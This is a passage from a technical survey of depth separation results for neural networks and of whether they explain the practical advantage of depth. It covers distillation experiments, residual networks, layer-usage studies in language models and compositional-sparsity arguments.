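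Their proven separation uses the target $\max(0,x^\top Ax)$ minus its mean, for a matrix with eigenvalues $\pm1/\sqrt d$. With hidden layers of about $d^{13/6}$ and $d^{2/3}$ neurons and enough examples, the depth-3 network reaches a mean squared error of order $d^{-1/6}$. A depth-2 network with mean squared error $\varepsilon$ must have width or some weight at least

$$C_1\exp\big(C_2\,\varepsilon^{-1/2}\log(d\varepsilon)\big).$$

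At $\varepsilon=d^{-1/6}$ this grows faster than any polynomial, but slowly. At $d=100$ the exponential is about 280 raised to the unspecified power $C_2$. The error $d^{-1/6}$ is then 0.46, compared with 0.67 for a network that outputs zero, and it does not fall to 0.1 until $d$ is a million. The contribution is the mechanism by which a network learns a nonlinear feature during training, and this mechanism does not depend on rotational symmetry.

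### Constant against logarithmic depth

These guarantees for balls, cones and quadratic features all compare a depth-2 network with one that has an extra layer. In July 2026, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, compared networks of any constant depth with networks whose depth grows like $\log d$. (They also cite other guarantees for depth-3 networks on targets with two levels, among them one by Dandi and co-authors from 2025.) The inputs are $d=2^m$ random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the target adds up products over blocks that double in size:

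$$x_1x_2+x_3x_4+\cdots,\qquad x_1x_2x_3x_4+\cdots,\qquad\ldots,\qquad x_1x_2\cdots x_d .$$

They scale each level to have the same share, $1/m$, of the mean square. The learner does not know which inputs belong together.

Each product in the target is made of two products from the level below, so a deep network can build the target one level at a time. Training goes through the layers in turn, adjusting one weight at a time. Each layer forms candidate products of the inputs and the features found so far, and keeps only those that correlate with the target. With 1,024 inputs, the target has 1,023 terms and a layer has about 2.1 million candidates, far fewer than the $2^{1024}$ possible products. The number of examples and the running time are polynomial. The features found at lower levels make this possible by narrowing down which longer products to test.

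The proof of the lower bound approximates a constant-depth network by a polynomial of degree far below $\sqrt d$. At least a third of the target's squared mass lies at degrees $\sqrt d$ and above, which no such polynomial can match. The network's $L_2$ error is therefore at least ¼ for any width polynomial in $d$ and all large $d$. The theorem requires smooth activations, which excludes the ReLU, and weight matrices that stretch vectors by at most a tiny power of $d$.

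The limit on stretching is essential, because without it depth 2 is enough. A product of $k$ signs is a parity, which $k$ ReLU neurons and a constant can compute. Adding up all the blocks gives $d\log_2d$ neurons, or 10,240 for 1,024 inputs, and this network computes the target exactly with no weight above 2 apart from the biases. Its first-layer matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of more than 1,000, while the theorem's condition for one hidden layer allows a factor of 1.014 at that dimension. The result separates deep networks from shallow ones that have weight matrices with small norm. It does not rule out that training could give a shallow network larger weights.

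### Counting examples instead of neurons

Parkinson and colleagues also measure networks by the size of their weights and place no limit on width. Their learner balances the error on the examples against the sum of squared weights, as weight decay does. With depth 2, it needs a number of examples exponential in $d$ to reach a small constant error on certain functions of two unit vectors, however it weighs the two terms. With depth 3, a number polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to reach any error $\varepsilon$.

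The paper shows that a depth-2 network can fit any $n$ examples exactly with weights that grow only mildly with $n$. The learner is designed to favour small weights, so it never picks a network with larger weights than these. Approximating the target at depth 2 takes exponentially large weights, so the learner cannot approximate it well until $n$ is exponential too. At depth 3, small weights are enough to approximate the target, and a standard bound on how well small-weight networks generalise then shows that polynomially many examples suffice. The paper also proves that any function the depth-2 learner can learn from polynomially many examples is learnable from polynomially many examples at depth 3.

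The theorem assumes that the learner finds the best trade-off between error and weight size, but gives no procedure for finding it. It shows how much data is needed but not whether gradient descent succeeds.

### Hard functions within reach of training

The next table lists the separations in which a gradient-based method provably trains the deeper network.

| Target | Inputs | What training adjusts | Cost for the deeper network | Limit on the shallower network |
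|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator of a ball | radial, heavy-tailed or bounded | output weights | polynomial, about $d^{36}$ examples | mean squared error of order $d^{-4}$ (heavy-tailed), or slow gradient descent (bounded) |
| Cone | radial, heavy-tailed | both hidden layers, with exact gradients | polynomial width and time | $L_2$ error of order $d^{-6}$ |
| $\max(0,x^\top Ax)$ minus its mean | uniform on a sphere | one step on the second layer, then output weights | about $d^4$ examples for the feature | superpolynomial width or weights at error $d^{-1/6}$ |
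| Products over doubling blocks | random signs | layer by layer, one weight at a time | polynomial | $L_2$ error ¼ if weight matrices are small |

In every row, part of the target is simple enough for a random or partly trained network to detect. A ball indicator falls as $\|x\|$ grows, $\max(0,x^\top Ax)$ contains a multiple of $x^\top Ax$, and the sum of products includes products of only two inputs. A shallow network can fit the same simple part, so these separations need either a shrinking error or a limit on the weights. The targets on which training provably fails, including the sawtooth, the finest fractals and the inner product over an unknown subset, have almost no simple part.

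Daniely's function $\sin(\pi d^3\langle x,x'\rangle)$ resembles the targets on which training fails. Nearly all its mass is at degrees close to $\pi d^3$, so its correlation with any function of Lipschitz constant $L$ is at most about $L/(4.4\,d^3)$, or $2\times10^{-7}L$ for $d=100$. With a smooth activation, each entry of the initial gradient is such a correlation. The bound shrinks only polynomially in $d$, so it does not prove that training fails, but the one-step method has almost no signal to amplify. The strongest depth-2 lower bounds at constant error are for rapidly oscillating targets, and none of the guarantees in the table covers such a target.

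## Whether separations explain the practical advantage of depth

Deep networks dominate practical machine learning, and papers on depth separations usually mention this early on. Eldan and Shamir cite "overwhelming empirical evidence as well as intuition" that depth matters. In their 2024 paper, Safran and colleagues call the evidence significant, but add that known separations "often involve contrived settings", whereas functions in machine learning are often smooth. Neither paper claims that its theorem explains why deep networks work. That conclusion needs four premises:

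1. Deeper networks do better than shallower ones of the same size.
2. They do better because they can represent functions that shallower ones cannot.
3. Real tasks require functions of the kind that is hard for depth 2.
4. A gap between depths 2 and 3 carries over to networks with dozens of layers.

### Copying deep networks with shallow ones

Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, cast doubt on the idea that depth helps at equal size. They trained networks to recognise speech sounds in TIMIT, a standard set of recordings. A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 2,000 ReLU neurons had an error rate of 21.9%. A network with about as many parameters (12 million) but a single hidden layer of 8,000 neurons had an error rate of 23.1%. Widening that layer to 400,000 neurons did not lower the error rate, which was 23.6%.

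They then trained the shallow networks to copy a more accurate model, an ensemble of nine convolutional networks. (In a convolutional layer, each neuron reads a small patch of the input, and neurons at different positions share weights.) The ensemble scored every possible answer for each training example, and the shallow networks learned to reproduce the scores. The scores carry more information than the correct label because they show which wrong answers were nearly right. The shallow network with 8,000 neurons then reached an error rate of 21.6%, slightly better than the deep network of the same size, and the one with 400,000 neurons reached 20.0%. A single convolutional network reached 19.5% with 13 million parameters, while the 400,000-neuron shallow network had 180 million.

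The copies were trained without new recordings, so a shallow network as accurate as the deep one was possible, but ordinary training had not produced it. Ba and Caruana concluded that "depth may make learning easier, but may not always be essential".

Their results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The copying network needed a convolutional layer and about 70 million parameters, and its error was 14.2%, compared with 11.0% for the ensemble of four deep convolutional networks that it copied. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, pointed out that this copy was 30 times larger than a single deep network of that kind. They repeated the experiment with a better teacher, an ensemble of 16 convolutional networks with 93.8% accuracy, and limited the size of the students. An automated search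 tuned the layer widths and training settings for each type of student. The table gives the accuracy of some students. The convolutional ones also have one fully connected hidden layer.

| Student network | 1 million parameters | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 2 hidden layers | 66.2% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| 5 hidden layers | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
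| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Depth clearly helps the convolutional students. A student with four convolutional layers and one million parameters beats every student with one convolutional layer, including those with 31.6 million parameters. The separation theorems describe the fully connected students, which gain 0.4 points at the smallest size and 4.1 at the largest when depth increases from 2 to 3. More hidden layers then reduce that gain. Adding a convolutional layer to the largest shallow student adds 17.5 points.

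Results from larger networks also support the first premise, although the comparisons control less tightly for size. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a 152-layer network with an error of 21.4% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An older 16-layer network had an error of 28.1% and used 15.3 billion operations per image, compared with 11.3 billion for the 152-layer network. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compares 132 language models on a public leaderboard. Deeper models scored higher, and depth remained a significant predictor of score in an analysis that controlled for other measures of scale.

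### Representation against ease of training

A successful copy proves that a shallow network can represent the function, but a failed copy may only mean that training fell short, as Urban and colleagues acknowledge. The shallow students had enough capacity to label the images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, which all land at different points when projected onto a generic direction in input space. A depth-2 network with 60,000 ReLU neurons that share this direction can therefore give each image any ten scores. It has about 660,000 separate parameters, fewer than the smallest student, though it would be useless on new images. The teacher's function may still be hard to represent at depth 2 over the whole range of natural photographs, but we cannot establish that from the accuracy figures.

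Kaiming He and colleagues found a case in which a network with more representational power performed worse. They trained "plain" networks, which stack convolutional layers, on ImageNet. The 34-layer network had a validation error of 28.54%, compared with 27.94% for the 18-layer one. Its training error was also higher, so overfitting cannot be the cause. The deeper network can represent everything the shallower one can, because it could copy the 18 layers and have the others pass their input through unchanged. Training did not find this solution or anything as good, even with three times as many steps.

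Residual connections fixed the problem by adding the input of each pair of layers to the pair's output. A pair then only has to learn a correction, and it passes its input through unchanged if its weights are zero. The 34-layer residual network had an error of 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for the 18-layer one, with no more parameters than the plain versions. Residual connections add little to what a network can represent, because a plain network with twice as many filters in every other layer could carry the input forward in the extra filters and compute the same function. The 3.5-point improvement over the plain 34-layer network therefore comes mostly from easier training.

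Ease of training does not explain everything, because the deeper residual network still beat the shallower one once both trained well. The extra layers might help by representing more functions, or through inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training method to favour some of the functions that fit the data over others. To test one source of this bias, Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, trained four networks on CIFAR-10: a five-layer convolutional network, the same network without weight sharing, and fully connected networks with two and five layers. The first two, whose neurons each take input from a small patch, did much better than the fully connected ones. A fully connected network with as many neurons in each layer can compute every function a patch-based network can, so the architecture that represents fewer functions did better here.

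Hardware is a weaker explanation, since it tends to favour width. A processor can compute the neurons in one layer in parallel, but it has to compute successive layers in order. Ba and Caruana's deep networks took 8 to 12 hours to train on the graphics processors of the time, while the shallow copies took one or two hours even when they had more parameters.

### How language models use their layers

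Recent experiments examine trained networks for signs that the extra layers compute something new. Language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) and update it at every layer. Each layer adds to the vector the outputs of an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and of a small network with one hidden layer.

Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and measured how much the later layers' updates changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect on later computation. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the later updates or on later tokens, although it still mattered for predicting the current token. The second half of the model seems mainly to adjust the probabilities of the next word.

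If the model used its depth to combine intermediate results, harder problems should involve later layers. The researchers found no sign of this on mathematics problems of increasing difficulty or on questions that require several reasoning steps. They also trained linear maps to predict the vectors inside a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those inside a separately trained 1.5-billion-parameter one. Each layer matched best with the layer at the same relative position, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers.

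These tests are small, with 10 examples for most of the main measurements and 20 for each difficulty level. The result may also depend on the training data. When the same group trained transformers from scratch on arithmetic, those models did use more layers for later steps.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied similar methods to Qwen 2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers. They define effective depth as the layer at which a model changes from building new features to refining its prediction, and they conclude that it is a roughly constant share of the total number of layers. But their estimates depend heavily on the measure. For the largest base model on school mathematics, one measure puts the change 73% of the way through the layers, and two others put it above 90%. For a small model, one measure puts it at layer 1 on school mathematics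 and at layers 20 and 24 on other tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are unstable.

Removing layers altogether gives similar evidence. *SimDiff* (2026) reports that Llama 2 7B keeps over 91% of its performance after losing a quarter of its 32 layers. Csordás and colleagues cite work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a general knowledge test, though performance in mathematics fell. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) urge caution about such results, because which layers look removable depends much more on the calibration setup used to score the pruned model than on the search method. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) finds that the pattern also varies with the architecture.

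Together these experiments weaken the claim that the last few dozen layers of a language model compute functions that a shallower model could not, but they do not show that a shallow network would be enough. Even the lower estimates of effective depth leave more than ten layers that build on each other, each with its own attention step and hidden layer, and a pruned network was deep before its layers were removed.

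### Functions built from small pieces

Generic smooth functions need exponentially many parameters at every depth, so if deep networks escape the curse on real tasks, those tasks must involve special functions. Poggio and colleagues propose that the special functions are compositions of pieces with few inputs each. Their main example is a binary tree. With eight inputs,

$$u_i=p_i(x_{2i-1},x_{2i})\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,4,\qquad v_1=q_1(u_1,u_2),\quad v_2=q_2(u_3,u_4),\qquad f(x)=r(v_1,v_2),$$

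where every $p_i$, both $q$'s and $r$ are smooth functions of two variables. Vision and language are supposed to have this form because objects consist of parts and sentences consist of phrases.

A deep network can copy the tree, using a small depth-2 network for every piece. If the pieces have $s$ bounded derivatives, each needs about $\varepsilon^{-2/s}$ neurons, and there are $d-1$ pieces. For depth-2 networks, Poggio and colleagues use the rate for general smooth functions of $d$ variables:

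$$\text{deep: }(d-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/s},\qquad\text{shallow: }\varepsilon^{-d/s}.$$

The deep formula leaves out the accumulation of errors from one level of the tree to the next. Their conditions on the pieces keep the slopes small, so the total error is at most the error per piece times the number of levels. Each piece must therefore be more accurate by that factor. For $s=2$ and an accuracy of 0.01, with all other constants left out, the formulas give:

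| Inputs $d$ | Pieces | Levels | Shallow formula | Deep formula | Deep, with accumulated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 3 | $10^8$ | 700 | 2,100 |
| 64 | 63 | 6 | $10^{64}$ | 6,300 | 37,800 |

A coarser accuracy would make little sense here, because the conditions also flatten the composed function. The largest value of a piece and the largest values of its derivatives must add up to at most 1, so every function in the class with 64 inputs stays within $1/7$ of a constant.

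The comparison in the table is uneven because the deep formula covers functions with the tree structure, while the shallow one describes the worst function in a much larger class. Poggio and colleagues justify this by saying that shallow networks "are blind to" the structure, since it does not appear in their architecture. But the weights of a depth-2 network can depend on the target function, so the network may exploit structure that is absent from its architecture. An exponential lower bound for this comparison must therefore be proved for functions that have the tree structure.

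Poggio and colleagues prove a lower bound for one class of compositions, but it is very weak. The worst-case error at width $w$ is at least of order $2^{-w/(d-1)}$, which with 64 inputs allows an error of 0.01 at a width of about 420. Their upper bound on the error for deep networks, of order $w^{-4/d}$, shrinks far more slowly, so the two bounds do not prove a gap between shallow and deep networks. For exponential gaps they cite Telgarsky and also Eldan and Shamir, whose targets have slopes that grow with the dimension or the depth. A better, later example is the inner product modulo 2, which is a binary tree of two-input pieces, with ANDs at the bottom and exclusive ORs above. At a fixed slope and accuracy it needs exponential width or weights at depth 2, so some tree functions are hard for shallow networks.

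Many others are easy, including the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_d$, which Poggio and colleagues treat as the model case. If the inputs are uniformly distributed over $[-1,1]$, the product of 64 inputs has an $L_2$ norm of about $5\times10^{-16}$, so a network that outputs zero approximates it almost perfectly. If every input is $+1$ or $-1$, the product is a parity. A depth-2 network can compute the parity of 64 inputs with 65 threshold neurons, although Poggio and colleagues claim that parity takes exponentially more units in a shallow network than in a deep one.

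### The claim that all computable functions are compositional

Two papers make the theory more general. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues prove in *Position* (2025) that every function computable in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, meaning it is composed of polynomially many pieces that each have a small fixed number of inputs. A program that runs in polynomial time can be translated into a circuit whose gates have at most three inputs, and replacing each gate with a few neurons gives a deep network of polynomial size. Poggio's *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (2025), which lists GPT-5 as a co-author, gives a version for inputs and outputs of limited precision. It calls depth a "mathematical necessity" for such functions.

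Poggio's example is a product of eight numbers, which he writes would take exponentially many neurons at depth 2. With a smooth activation, 256 neurons at that depth can approximate the product to any accuracy, because it is a signed sum of the eighth powers of $\pm x_1\pm\dots\pm x_8$. A tree that multiplies the numbers in pairs needs four neurons for each of its seven products, or 28 in total. Depth does save neurons here, but with only eight inputs the exponential count is still small.

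The theorem proves that deep networks are sufficient, but it does not show whether shallow ones fail. Addition and parity are computable in polynomial time yet easy at depth 2, so being computable in polynomial time cannot explain why a particular task needs depth. For most depths, it is also unproved that more depth is necessary, because strong lower bounds for constant-depth threshold circuits remain an open problem. The construction also does not resemble networks in use, since its depth can grow with the running time of the program.

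Danhofer and colleagues accept that representation is only part of the explanation. If one-way functions exist, as cryptographers believe, some functions with small circuits cannot be learned efficiently from examples by any algorithm. They argue that real tasks have extra structure that makes learning possible, and that architectures and training data can supply hints, such as the small patches in a convolutional layer. This account of why deep learning works is plausible, but it relies on inductive bias to explain much of what the depth separation was supposed to explain.

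### Data with few degrees of freedom

Another view is that real inputs vary in far fewer ways than their number of coordinates suggests. A photograph of a face has millions of pixel values, but most combinations of values do not look like a face. If the inputs lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, the exponent in the approximation rate can depend on $k$ instead of $d$. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) covers this case and also shows that, for compositions, the rate for deep networks depends on the largest number of inputs to any piece.

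Low-dimensional inputs also help shallow networks. If the inputs lie in a flat $k$-dimensional subspace, only the part of each weight vector inside the subspace affects the output. A depth-2 network with $d$ inputs then acts as one with $k$ inputs, and about $\varepsilon^{-k/s}$ neurons are enough. For $k=4$, $s=2$ and an accuracy of 0.01, this is 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants, whether $d$ is 100 or a million. Similar rates hold on curved $k$-dimensional surfaces defined by polynomial equations, because only on the order of $n^k$ polynomials of degree $n$ are linearly independent on such a surface, though the constant depends on the surface.

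That constant can reintroduce the curse of dimensionality. For example, a one-dimensional path along the edges of a 100-dimensional cube can visit all $2^{100}$ corners. If the inputs concentrate at those corners, the inner product modulo 2 is as hard for depth-2 networks as before. To avoid the curse, the data must lie on a low-dimensional surface that isn't so long and folded that it fills the space.

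If this view is right, shallow networks do not face the curse of dimensionality on real tasks, and depth must help for some other reason. But the view does not explain the gap between fully connected and convolutional students on CIFAR-10, since both were trained on the same images, so the data had the same low dimension for both. Patches seem to give an advantage that low dimension alone does not.

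### From depth 3 to dozens of layers

Eldan and Shamir's theorem compares fully connected networks of depths 2 and 3, so it doesn't show whether a 34-layer network should outperform an 18-layer one. Safran's hierarchy covers every pair of adjacent depths, but with inputs exponentially far from the origin.

Mathematicians do not know whether ReLU networks of unlimited width can compute more functions with depth greater than 3. Every ReLU network computes a continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, and Safran notes that depth-3 networks might be able to compute all such functions exactly. Recent work proves that they can with up to nine inputs. If this holds for any number of inputs, a practical advantage of 100 layers over 50 would come from how many neurons the network needs or how well it trains.

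Attention also breaks the assumption behind the depth-2 bounds, which is that the network is a sum of ridge functions. In a transformer, attention scores a pair of tokens by the inner product of two vectors computed from them, and then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Take Daniely's two unit vectors $x$ and $x'$ as the tokens, use their plain inner products as scores, and let $t=\langle x,x'\rangle$. The weight that the first token gives to the second is

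$$\frac{e^t}{e^t+e},$$

because $\langle x,x\rangle=1$. This weight increases with $t$, so the hidden layer that follows can turn it into the target $\sin(\pi d^3t)$. With $d=100$, about 7 million neurons are enough for a uniform error of 0.1, whereas Daniely's lower bound for fully connected depth-2 networks is $3\times10^{55}$. One transformer layer can therefore compute a function that a fully connected network with one hidden layer cannot approximate at any realistic size.

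Weight sharing does not weaken the lower bounds. A convolutional layer followed by a linear output is a depth-2 network in which many neurons have the same weights. On an image with 1,024 positions, a lower bound of $10^{20}$ neurons means at least about $10^{17}$ different filters. Whether the deeper network stays small under weight sharing depends on the target. For radial functions it does, since the depth-3 construction applies the same squaring function to every input and adds up the results. A convolutional first layer with patches of one input can do this with $d$ times fewer distinct weights.

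Language models can also use more time in place of more depth. Each token a model writes while reasoning becomes input for the next pass through the layers, so a 64-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 64,000 layer steps in sequence. Hu and colleagues found no increase in effective depth in models trained to reason at length, and attribute these models' better results to the longer text. Danhofer and colleagues cite Eran Malach's theorem that for every function computable in polynomial time, there is a data set, with the intermediate steps spelled out, from which even a linear next-token predictor learns to approximate the function.
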